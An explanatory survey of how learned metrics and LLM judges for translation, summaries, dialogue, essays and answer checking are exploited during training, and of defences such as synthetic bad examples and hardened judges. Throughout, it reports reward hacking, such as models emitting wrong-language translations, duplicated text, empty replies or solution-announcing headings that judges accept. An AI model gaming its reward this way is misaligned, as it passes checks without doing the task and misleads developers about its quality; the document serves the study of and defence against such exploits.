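When translations were optimised against MetricX-24 alone, more than nine in ten were in the wrong language. Liu and colleagues show several bad outputs for an English sentence about gymnastics that should have been translated into Chinese. On MetricX-24's scale, where 0 is best, a Korean translation scored 2.4, an English paraphrase 3.1 and a Chinese translation with an invented clause 2.1. All three scores are better than 5, the score a translation with one major error should get.

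Another of these outputs contains the Chinese translation twice, separated by a heading that means "Chinese translation", and scores 2.9. A model with half a billion parameters did this in every output, though larger ones did not. Liu and colleagues think MetricX-24 treats the second copy as a reference, because the metric was also trained on inputs that contain one. It had detected nearly all the exact duplicates in the test by Juraska and colleagues, but that test did not include the variant that optimisation produced.

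The language check gives any output in the wrong language the worst possible reward, −25. The word alignment score uses a multilingual network to match words in the source with words in the translation. It combines the matched share of each text into an F1 score, which counts for up to 20 points. For example, the German sentence about the train to Prague has nine words. An eight-word translation with every word matched has an F1 score of 0.94. Adding *and passengers should bring warm clothes* adds six unmatched words and lowers the F1 score to 0.70, which reduces the reward by about 5 points.

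Models could also exploit the alignment score by mixing languages, because words copied from the source match perfectly. Liu and colleagues had to add a second tool that finds and masks such words. With all the safeguards in place, human judges preferred the trained model's output to the original's in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese cases (with 34% ties) and 51% of English–Kannada cases (with 39% ties).

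xCOMET has been exploited too. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, trained small language models to translate maths problems into English before solving them. When xCOMET supplied the translation reward, one of the two models learned to copy the source text for several languages. Its German–English quality, as rated by a Gemini model from 0 to 100, fell from 84 to 51. The reward for a correct answer had three times the weight of the translation reward, but it didn't prevent the copying, probably because the model could solve many German problems without translating them. COMETKiwi and chrF++ held up better, and both improved translation on average. That is a little surprising for COMETKiwi, since a version of it did worst in the Canadian test of wrong-language output.

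### Combining several rewards

Some developers use more than one metric from the start. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) describes rewards based on BLEU, COMETKiwi or both, which a model receives only if its answer has the required format. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the five rewards that Google's translation team used for its open TranslateGemma models: MetricX-24 without references, a model that marks individual errors, chrF, a judge of whether the text sounds native, and a general reward model. Only chrF uses a reference translation. It probably also penalises output in the wrong language, since Korean output, for example, shares hardly any characters with a Chinese reference.

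Google doesn't describe any exploits of the metrics used as rewards. Professional translators rated the largest TranslateGemma model better than the Gemma 3 model it started from in seven of ten language pairs and about equal in two. In Japanese–English it was worse, with an average error score of 13.4 against 11.6, because it mistranslated more names. This resembles the weakness Amrhein and Sennrich found in COMET, but the model also had supervised training, so the rewards may not be the cause.

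These human ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores, because Google used MetricX-24 both in training, to select data and as a reward, and in evaluation. Google also reports gains on COMET-22, but that metric is not necessarily an independent check. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used COMET to choose the best of 20 English–Chinese translations. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4 and the MetricX score also improved slightly, but chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Developers train most neural metrics on similar data, so the metrics probably share some errors, and optimising for one can raise the scores of others without a matching gain in quality.

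### Whether synthetic training prevented any exploits

The table lists the exploits that appeared in reinforcement learning, and whether the metric had trained on synthetic examples of them.

| Exploit | Metric | Synthetic examples in training? | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | MetricX-24 | No | Language check |
| Source paraphrased in its own language | MetricX-24 | No | Language check |
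| Added text | MetricX-24 | No | Word alignment |
| Translation given twice | MetricX-24 | Prepared but not used | Not seen in larger models |
| Omission | MetricX-24 | Yes | Word alignment |
| Source copied | xCOMET | Not among its synthetic hallucinations | Using COMETKiwi or chrF++ instead |

Almost all of these failures were missing from the synthetic data, and nobody reports a model that learned to produce empty lines or gibberish to score well on MetricX-24. The exception is omission, which was in the synthetic data and which Liu and colleagues list among the exploits, but the evidence for it is weak because they don't count cases. Outputs became much shorter when models were optimised against MetricX-24 alone, but nearly all of them were in the wrong language, and the same content can take fewer tokens in another language. With the language check added, outputs were longer than the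 human translations.

Models trained against MetricX-24 might have avoided the failures covered by its synthetic examples even without that data. He and colleagues saw much the same exploits, wrong languages and added text, with an older metric trained on human ratings. Also, optimisation can only reinforce outputs that a model sometimes produces, and a competent translation model rarely produces gibberish.

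No published study appears to have compared translation models trained against versions of the same metric built with and without synthetic examples. In the closest experiment, Amrhein and Sennrich only chose among existing samples, and they looked at wrong numbers and names rather than degenerate outputs. Google could run this comparison with the four versions of MetricX-24 it has already trained, by using each as the only reward for the same translation model and counting the empty, truncated and unrelated outputs.

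## Scorers of summaries, dialogue and essays

Google's tests of MetricX-24 on scripted errors do not show how well the metric recognises similar errors in the output of real systems. Researchers working on summaries, dialogue and student writing also trained scorers on manufactured errors, in some cases years before MetricX, and several tested this more directly by checking their scorers on real text.

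### Factual errors in summaries

A fluent summary can still get the facts wrong, for instance by naming the wrong person. In 2019 there was no training set of such errors, and crowdworkers disagreed too much to produce a reliable one. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues therefore made their own from CNN and Daily Mail articles in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019). Their script picks a sentence from an article and treats it as if it came from a summary. It labels both the sentence and a paraphrase, made by translating the sentence into another language and back, "consistent". It then swaps a name, a number or a pronoun, or negates a verb (*Snow was predicted* becomes *Snow wasn't predicted*), and labels the result "inconsistent".

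The script also repeats or deletes random words without changing the label, so that the scorer learns to ignore this noise. *Snow was was predicted* still counts as consistent, because the scorer is meant to check facts and real summarisers sometimes repeat words by mistake. MetricX's developers, by contrast, labelled repetition as a severe failure.

The team used 1,003,355 of these examples, split almost evenly between the two labels, to fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model. They tested the resulting scorer, FactCC, on 503 sentences from real summarisers that they had labelled themselves. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct sentences it accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects, was 74%, where guessing gets 50%. When they trained the same network on existing, more carefully made datasets for the related tasks of logical inference and fact-checking, it scored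 about 52%.

When errors are rare, a scorer with a balanced accuracy of 74% can produce mostly false alarms. If 14% of sentences contain an error, and the scorer catches 74% of those and accepts 74% of the correct ones, only about a third of the sentences it flags are wrong. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved summaries that violate common sense. People spot these errors easily, but Kryściński and colleagues found them hard to express as rules for a script.

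### Scripted errors and real errors

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested whether detectors trained on synthetic errors recognise real ones. They compared two ways of making the errors. The first applied FactCC's swaps and negations. The second took a paraphrasing model's tenth-best paraphrase of a reference summary and labelled any new information in it as an error. Each method produced 40,000 to 50,000 training examples for each of two news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, which uses the first sentence of each BBC article as its summary.

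The table gives the balanced accuracy, in percent, of a detector that checks each grammatical link between two words in the summary. "Same script" means new synthetic errors made the same way as the training examples.

| Collection | Synthetic errors in training | Same script | Real summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Swaps and negations | 95.4 | 76.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Low-ranked paraphrases | 97.3 | 72.1 |
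| XSum | Swaps and negations | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| XSum | Low-ranked paraphrases | 97.1 | 53.0 |

All four detectors do very well on errors from their own script, but on real summaries two are mediocre and two are nearly useless. A developer could not have told from the "same script" column which detectors would do better on real summaries. MetricX-24's 96% on truncated translations comes from the same kind of test.

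Goyal and Durrett read samples of the errors to find out why. Summarisers trained on CNN/Daily Mail make most of their errors when they compress or merge sentences. One summary described two boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Every name in that sentence appears in the article, so a detector trained to look for swapped names has little evidence of an error. XSum summarisers more often add information that the article doesn't contain, which accounts for 60% of their errors.

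Wrong labels may also have contributed to the failure on XSum. Both methods assume that the reference summaries are correct, but according to earlier research that Goyal and Durrett cite, about three-quarters of XSum's references contain unsupported claims. Many examples labelled correct must therefore have contained the kind of error that the detector was supposed to catch. The detector could still do well on the script's errors by learning to recognise swaps.

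Human labels worked better than synthetic errors, but only on summaries from the same dataset. Trained on 2,000 labelled XSum summaries, a small fraction of the size of the synthetic data, the same detector reached 78.7% on XSum but 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, well below the detectors trained on synthetic errors. Within XSum, though, labels for some summarisers' errors worked about as well on the output of a summariser that wasn't in the training data. The kind of error evidently mattered more than whether a person or a script had supplied the example.

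Real examples were also needed to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on the script's errors rose steadily during training, but accuracy on real CNN/Daily Mail summaries fluctuated. Both teams used the same 931 hand-labelled sentences to choose the best saved version, so their results for "synthetic" training on CNN/Daily Mail depend on some human labelling. A developer without such labels would probably get worse results.

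The gap should be smaller for the simplest degenerate outputs, such as empty lines, because a synthetic empty line is identical to one that a system produces. A synthetic name swap resembles only some of the mistakes a summariser makes.

### Irrelevant replies in dialogue

Dialogue researchers have long trained scorers to accept the real next line of a conversation and reject a random line from another conversation. These random lines take no extra work to produce as bad examples, but they make the task easy because they usually share no words or topic with the conversation.

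Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, had people write harder irrelevant replies. Their dataset, DailyDialog++, has five good replies for each of 19,071 conversations. For 11,429 of these, it also has five "adversarial" replies, which are irrelevant but borrow words from the conversation. In one conversation, a speaker boasts that doing 30 push-ups a minute is a piece of cake, and an adversarial reply asks whether the other person would like to eat a piece of cake before the gym.

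They trained several scorers on random replies, adversarial replies or both, using 80% of the conversations. The table gives accuracy in percent on equal numbers of good and bad replies, so guessing would get 50%. BERT+DNN is a small network on top of an unchanged BERT, RUBER-Large is an older type of recurrent network, and DEB is a version of BERT that they first trained on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges.

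| Scorer | Bad replies in training | Random replies | Adversarial replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | Random | 74.67 | 60.14 |
| | Adversarial | 60.49 | 87.67 |
| | Both | 73.87 | 86.61 |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.35 | 68.94 |
| | Adversarial | 63.99 | 90.49 |
| | Both | 79.91 | 86.54 |
| DEB | Random | 88.29 | 66.75 |
| | Adversarial | 86.24 | 82.04 |
| | Both | 88.67 | 92.65 |

Training on one kind of bad reply helped only partly with the other. As expected, training on random replies didn't prepare the scorers for the harder adversarial ones, but the reverse also failed for BERT+DNN and RUBER-Large. Those two could reject the adversarial reply about cake before gym and still accept a reply from an unrelated conversation. They may have learned to treat words borrowed from the conversation as a sign of a bad reply, which works only for the adversarial replies. They may also have used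 length, since the adversarial replies average 14 words and the good ones 10.

DEB lost only two points on random replies when it was trained on adversarial ones. However, its earlier Reddit training had included huge numbers of random replies as bad examples, so the small loss isn't clear evidence that adversarial training transfers to random replies. RUBER-Large had similar training on 20 million Reddit conversations and still lost 18 points. Training on both kinds of replies was the safest choice for all three scorers.

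When DEB had trained only on random replies, it rejected 45.6% of the adversarial ones. Adding 500 adversarial replies from 100 conversations, 1% of the available set, to the training data raised this to 70.85% but slightly reduced DEB's accuracy on random and good replies.

Training on random replies did little to help the scorers detect scrambled text. When Sai and colleagues jumbled the words of good replies, DEB still accepted 69% of them, compared with 88% of the originals.

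For a test on real output, the team had people rate replies from five dialogue systems to 100 conversations. The scorers, trained with random replies, ranged from useless to fairly good:

| Scorer | Accuracy on random replies (%) | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 74.67 | 0.01 |
| RUBER | 78.18 | 0.13 |
| RUBER-Large | 82.35 | 0.26 |
| DEB | 88.27 | 0.52 |

The artificial test ranked the scorers correctly but did not show that BERT+DNN's scores for real systems were close to random. Sai and colleagues don't report whether adding adversarial replies to the training data improves agreement with human judgments, the result most useful to developers.

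Bad replies are expensive to collect from people, so in more recent work language models write some of them. *DRE* (2025), which combines small and large language models to score dialogue, still uses DailyDialog++, describing it as the only available dataset with several human-annotated replies per conversation. For two other collections, it uses GPT-4 to write five good and five adversarial replies to each conversation and then revise them. This provides enough replies, but each label depends on GPT-4 having followed its instructions. For DailyDialog++, by contrast, two annotators checked every adversarial reply and another person made a final check.

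### Essays that repeat, shuffle or make no sense

Essay writers have a reason to fool automated graders. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), first circulated as *Calling Out Bluff*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues tested five graders on a public collection of nearly 13,000 school essays. They altered up to a quarter of an essay by repeating, deleting or shuffling its sentences, or by adding song lyrics, speeches or false statements. EASE, an older grader, scored about 82% of the altered essays higher than the originals. The best grader, a recurrent network, did so for about 7%.

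They also submitted nonsense essays from BABEL, a program that takes three keywords and strings obscure words into grammatical sentences. These essays deserve a zero, but on a question marked from 0 to 60, different graders' average scores for them ranged from 21.9 to 53. Even the recurrent network, which had handled altered essays well, gave them an average of 33.9.

The 53 came from a BERT-based grader whose developers had used shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays to make it more robust. On every question, its score for nonsense was the highest or second highest among the five graders. BABEL's essays contain keywords from the question and have no paragraphs in the wrong order, so they may not have resembled either kind of bad essay that the grader's developers had prepared for.

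Newer networks have fixed some of these problems. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 15,528 essays that humans had scored from 1 to 6. The model agreed closely with human raters, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table shows how much each change to the test essays moved the score on average.

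| Change | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| All words scrambled | −2.10 |
| Passages reordered | −0.06 |
| Ten impressive words added | −0.09 |
| Pompous, meaningless paragraph added | −0.05 |
| Essay given twice | +0.93 |
| Essay given three times | +1.28 |

Like MetricX-24, this grader detected gibberish without training on synthetic examples of it. But nearly 80% of essays gained at least a point when their text was doubled. Ordinary human ratings were enough to train MetricX-24 to penalise doubled translations, but in essay grading they seem to train the model to score doubled text higher, because longer essays tend to get higher scores and nothing in the input shows how long an essay should be.

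Ravindran and Choi note that simple preprocessing can detect duplicates. They suggest adversarial training as a possible defence but didn't try it, and they tested only one grader.

### Retraining the graders

Kabra and colleagues tried retraining on altered essays, which they labelled with unusual care. They asked 200 people to score original and altered essays, then calculated the average penalty people gave for each type of damage. Each altered essay's label was the original essay's score minus that penalty, which was 2 points for bad grammar. Altered essays made up half of the new training data.

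Retraining brought only marginal gains, both on the type of damage used in training and on other types. By one of the team's measures it made the graders worse, because more of the altered essays outscored their originals. The team doesn't explain these results. A fixed penalty may be too small a signal when a grader's scores hardly respond to the damage, or the graders may have been unable to represent the damage at all. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, found that three graders behaved as if an essay were an unordered collection of words. Shuffling the sentences changed the scores by only 2% to 10%, and about half of the changes were increases. A grader that ignores order can't learn to penalise shuffling from any number of shuffled essays.

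Retraining worked better for short answers. *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) used ten school questions, each with 1,278 to 1,808 training answers. The researchers generated 25,000 worthless answers with 25 methods, from random letters to shuffled words. A grader based on counts of letter and word sequences gave zero to about 77% of them, and a neural grader gave zero to 53%. The first grader gave the string in the title full marks on one question, apparently because it contains letter pairs, such as *kg*, that are common in correct answers.

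Ding and colleagues then added 1,000 worthless answers made by a single method to the first grader's training data and tested it on all the methods. Shuffled correct answers gave the best protection. On average, training on them also improved rejection of the other kinds, and it reduced accuracy on real answers less than the other two countermeasures in the study. This makes sense, because a shuffled answer has all the right words and the grader can reject it only by using their order, whereas it can reject random letters without doing so. The retrained grader still accepted some nonsense, and Ding and colleagues left the neural grader, which had the bigger problem, for future work.

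Ding and colleagues call adversarial training the most promising countermeasure they tried, so Singla and colleagues are too harsh when they cite this study as evidence that it is ineffective. But their alternative is reasonable. They leave the grader unchanged and build separate detectors. One detector uses a language model trained on normal essays to flag any essay whose wording is unusually improbable. It needs no bad examples, so nobody has to list every failure mode in advance.

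### Stress tests across tasks

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, applied the same kind of damage to translations, summaries and free-form text. They started with good human-written texts, damaged all of them in one way, and counted a metric as failing if the damaged set scored at least as well on average. This is a lenient test, but many metrics failed parts of it:

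| Damage | Some of the metrics that failed |
|---|---|
| Truncation | BERTScore, BARTScore, reference-free COMET, UniEval |
| Source copied | BARTScore, reference-free COMET, UniEval |
| Repetition | BARTScore, metrics based on a language model's probabilities |
| Sentences reordered | MAUVE, BARTScore |

UniEval is the most relevant of these metrics, because its developers trained it on constructed good and bad examples. It scores a summary by asking a language model a question, such as whether the summary is coherent, and measuring the probability that the model answers "Yes". He, Zhang and colleagues replaced each summary with a sentence that claimed to be a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. That sentence scored 0.905, while the real summaries averaged 0.864. Training on constructed examples evidently did not prepare UniEval for text that supplies the answer to its question. ROUGE,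 an older metric that counts shared words, gave the fake summary less than half the score of the real ones.

Some blind spots come from the pretrained network inside a metric rather than from missing training examples. Adding synthetic examples would target the wrong part of the metric. MAUVE, for example, compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, using the vector that a pretrained network produces at the last word of each text. With GPT-2 as the network, replacing ten word pieces at the start of every text with random ones lowered the score by 1.3%, while doing so at the end lowered it by 99.4%, because GPT-2's vector at the last word mostly reflects the words just before it. With RoBERTa, errors at the start lowered the score by 96%.

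### When the script cannot know the right label

A random sentence is almost never a correct translation of the source, but a random reply sometimes fits a conversation because many replies are acceptable. When Sai and colleagues had people check 500 random replies, about 5% were relevant, even though the team had already excluded short replies such as *Thank you*, which could fit almost anywhere. They also told the people writing good replies to avoid such lines. This reduces labelling errors, but the scorer learns almost nothing about short replies, which are common in real conversations.

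Some other labels that work for translations are unsafe for summaries. A source sentence copied unchanged is a failure in translation, but it counts as consistent in FactCC's training data, and a summary may well consist of copied sentences. MetricX's developers set the penalty for a truncated translation by the share of the text that was missing. A script can't do the same for summaries, because they are supposed to leave things out. An empty summary contains no false statement, so it would be wrong to label it "inconsistent", but labelling it "consistent" would teach a scorer to accept it.

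An essay has no source text to match, and altering one doesn't always make it worse. In the survey by Kabra and colleagues, most people gave altered essays lower scores, but 11% gave higher scores after random sentences were deleted, and about 14% did so after sentences were shuffled or repeated. Some of these raters were probably careless, but others may have been right, since a weak essay can improve when it loses a bad sentence.

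Short answers are the hardest case. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a question asks what pandas like to eat, and *bamboo* is a complete answer. A script that shuffles the words of correct answers and labels the results as worthless would leave this one-word answer unchanged and mark it wrong. *Pendas are eating bambboo* should also get credit, though half of its words are misspelled. When Ding and colleagues filtered out answers made up mostly of non-words, they also removed 3.6% of the real students' answers.

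## Judges that check answers

Developers also check short answers when training language models to reason. They often reward a model for reaching the right final answer, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training works much as it does for translation, but the reward comes from a checker that compares each solution with a reference answer.

Many checkers are programs with fixed rules. They almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject correct ones in an unexpected form, such as *180 minutes* when the reference is *3 hours*. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (first circulated as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*), Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that such programs rejected 14% of correct answers to mathematics problems on average, and more than 40% in general science. A judge can recognise different forms of the same answer, and *Reasoning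 over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong judge matters most when answers are hard to verify. However, some judges accept replies that contain no answer.

### Collapse under a fooled judge

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that failed in this way. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge its answers. Early in training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, 94% of its replies were the same two-word heading, and nearly all the others were phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge accepted about 90% of these replies, even though it had the reference answers.

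The training objective explains why nothing stopped the collapse. If the reward is 1 for YES and 0 for NO, and the judge accepts every correct answer, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \Pr(\text{correct}) + \Pr(\text{wrong but accepted}).$$

Training increases the sum, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that it does so regardless of which of the two terms grows. Suppose a model solves 60% of the questions and the judge rejects its other attempts. Its average reward is 0.6, while a heading that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns an average of 0.9.

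Random errors in a checker do much less harm than errors the model can trigger at will. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, shows that correct answers receive, on average, $1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$ more reward than wrong ones, where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers accepted and $\rho^{-}$ the share of correct answers rejected. If the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, both at random, the difference is still 0.6, so the model mostly learns more slowly. The survey also describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker accepted any reply containing a certain word. The trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

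### How often judges accept worthless replies

To find out how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues tested judges with ten worthless replies on about 18,000 questions from five test sets. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were generic openings, three in English and one each in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers prompted the general-purpose models to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

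The table shows the false positive rate, which is the share of worthless replies that a judge accepts as correct. The last column gives the highest rate for any single reply on any single test set.

| Judge | Average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge, fine-tuned for checking answers | 14.3 | 54.1 |
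| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

The larger Qwen model did far worse than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer instead of the reply. As a partial check, they removed the question from the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question there to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%.

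A judge's false positive rate depends heavily on the prompt and other details of the test. Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B, using 471 mathematics questions, and found that it accepted replies made of meaningless symbols only 0.4% of the time. They used different prompts and symbols, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

### Training on first sentences

Zhao and colleagues' remedy starts with an existing set of 160,000 training items for judges. Each item has a question, a reference answer, a model's reply and a YES or NO verdict. The verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, the model that failed as a judge in the collapsed run, but here it was judging real attempts.

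Zhao and colleagues sampled 20,000 of the questions and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO. One such sentence says only that the mode, median and average of some donations need to be found. The method resembles the undertranslation examples for MetricX, except that every shortened solution gets the worst label. That label makes sense because the answer usually comes at the end of a solution. A few first sentences may contain the answer, which would make the label wrong, and the researchers mention no check for this. They did check that none of the ten test replies appeared in the training data.

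They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 items, minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,\,a^*,\,o,\,y)} \log P_\theta(y \mid q, a^*, o),$$

where $q$ is the question, $a^*$ the reference answer, $o$ the reply, $y$ the correct verdict and $P_\theta$ the probability the judge gives that verdict. A judge that gives NO a probability of only 1% for a first sentence adds 4.6 to the loss. At 99%, it adds 0.01. One training item in nine is synthetic, a much larger share than in MetricX.

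### What the added sentences changed

The resulting judge, Master-RM, accepted 0.1% of the worthless replies on average. However, most of the improvement over the original model came from the ordinary training items, as shown by a baseline that another team had already fine-tuned from the same model on those 160,000 items alone. The table also gives accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, a public test of answer checking, and agreement with human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement.

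| Training | False positives, average (%) | False positives, worst (%) | Agreement with humans | VerifyBench-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 | 80.2 |
| 160,000 ordinary items | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 82.5 |
| Ordinary items and 20,000 first sentences | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 84.4 |

Of the total fall of 12.5 percentage points, 11.5 came with the ordinary items and 1.0 with the first sentences. A different prompt may explain part of the first drop but not the second, because the two fine-tuned judges share a prompt. Surprisingly, real attempts at an answer taught the judge to reject replies that don't attempt one. Perhaps fine-tuning taught it to compare the reply with the reference instead of solving the question, which would fit the effect of removing the question from the prompt.

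Training on the first sentences did not make the judge noticeably worse at assessing real attempts. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues reported that Master-RM gave the same verdict as GPT-4o 96% of the time, as often as the baseline did. GPT-4o accepts many worthless replies, so it is a poor standard for those, but this comparison used real attempts. For the latest version, five of the researchers also judged 500 answers, which produced the human agreement figures in the table.

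Almost all of the gain from the first sentences appeared on NaturalReasoning, where they reduced the average rate from the baseline's 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four test sets, the baseline's average rate was already 0.1% or lower. The next table breaks down the NaturalReasoning results by type of reply, with averages calculated from the published rates. It includes a larger Master-RM with 32 billion parameters.

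| Reply | Baseline, 7B (%) | Master-RM, 7B (%) | Master-RM, 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 11.5 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Punctuation mark | 4.7 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Opening in English | 8.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Opening in another language | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.7 |

The synthetic examples were all full opening sentences, so they did not cover blanks or punctuation marks. The large drop on blanks is therefore evidence that the training carried over to new kinds of failure, at least for the 7B judge. The near-zero rate on openings in other languages is not evidence of this, because the baseline rejected those just as reliably. The 32B judge has no baseline, so its gain is unknown, but it did better on English openings, the type closest to its training data, than on the other three types.

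Zhao and colleagues tested only very short replies. They did not try long, wrong solutions with a worthless phrase attached, and they did not repeat the collapsed run with Master-RM as the judge.

### A test with new replies

Li, Wu and Liu (2025) independently tested the published Master-RM in *AdvJudge-Zero*, which has since been accepted for NeurIPS 2026. They collected many short replies that fool general-purpose judges and tried them on both Master-RM and its baseline. They report the share of questions on which at least one reply fools the model, which is higher than the average success rate across replies.

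| Test set | Baseline (%) | Master-RM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MATH | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| GSM8K | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Multi-subject | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The first sentences made almost no difference here, which suggests that most of Master-RM's resistance comes from ordinary fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because Li and colleagues did not use NaturalReasoning, where Master-RM had gained the most. When they attached the same replies to wrong solutions, both judges rejected every one, which partly fills a gap in the original tests.

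Li and colleagues wrongly describe Master-RM as trained on the ten test replies, which Zhao and colleagues had kept out of the training data. So when Li and colleagues apply what they call the Master-RM recipe to another judge, they are testing a different method.

### A hardened judge in training

Li and colleagues also trained models against the same judge with and without added protection, a comparison that is missing for Master-RM and MetricX.

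The judge, Qwen3-30B, accepted at least one of the new replies on nearly every question. It was then fine-tuned on 10,000 examples to make it harder to fool. Half were correct answers with untidy text in front, labelled YES, which presumably kept the judge from rejecting anything that looked odd. The other half, labelled NO, included worthless replies, realistic wrong answers, and plausible solutions with worthless text inside them. Fine-tuning cut the judge's false positive rate from 98% to 0.4% on replies found with other model families, and the judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers.

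They then used each judge to train a model with half a billion parameters, ten times on MATH and ten times on GSM8K. Each MATH run produced 8,000 replies and counted as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones.

| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs, GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong replies accepted per MATH run | 655 | 42 |
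| Correct answers, MATH (%) | 15.4 | 19.0 |

Of the wrong replies the original judge accepted, 88% were empty. Li and colleagues report that their set of worthless replies did not cover this exploit, yet hardening reduced the number of accepted empty replies from 11,594 to 74 over the 20 runs. This is better evidence that hardening carries over to new exploits than a test on fixed replies would be, because the model was rewarded for finding any reply the judge still accepted. A rule that rejects empty replies would also have blocked most of the false positives, though the model might then have found another exploit.

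The experiment is small, and the hardened judge did not give complete protection. In two of its ten MATH runs, replies still shrank to under 30 words on average. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, exploited the original judge less, and the judge accepted 96 to 191 wrong replies in each of three runs. Li and colleagues did not train this larger model against the hardened judge.

The choice of bad examples can matter more than their number. Li and colleagues compared two sets of ten worthless replies for training Omni-Judge. One set covered many types, while the other contained the replies that had fooled judges most often. Training on the varied set reduced the false positive rate on unfamiliar replies from 30% to 4%, but training on the other raised it to 98%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

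### More accurate but easier to exploit

A judge can become better at checking real answers while also becoming easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to check answers that a rule-based program had rejected. After fine-tuning, the model recognised 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

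They then used it in training, together with the rule-based program. For about 450 steps, its rewards matched GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers. After that, its rewards surged while GPT-4o's assessment fell, because the model in training had discovered that single symbols and long strings of gibberish earned a reward. Tests on fixed replies gave only a partial warning:

| Worthless reply | Accepted before fine-tuning (%) | Accepted after (%) |
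|---|---|---|
| Meaningless symbols | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Persuasive opening | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| Gibberish | 20.8 | 10.6 |

Fine-tuning had made the judge better at rejecting gibberish, yet gibberish was one of the two main exploits. Before fine-tuning, the judge accepted nearly a quarter of the symbol replies, but no model exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to find the flaw. If so, stronger models would be more likely to exploit a judge, but in Li and colleagues' experiment the stronger model did so less. Both could be right, since a stronger model is better at finding exploits but gains less from them when it can solve the questions.

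Ordinary fine-tuning made Zhao and colleagues' baseline more resistant to worthless replies and Huang and colleagues' judge mostly less resistant. One difference is that the baseline gives its verdict immediately, while the other judge first writes out its reasoning, which a misleading reply can derail. Huang and colleagues also tested xVerify-3B, a fine-tuned judge that gives its verdict directly. It accepted at most about 1% of the worthless replies in each of the six main categories. When they used it in training, the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the model being trained kept improving. But a direct verdict isn't enough to make a judge resistant, since Qwen2.5-72B also gave direct verdicts and accepted two-thirds of Zhao and colleagues' worthless replies.

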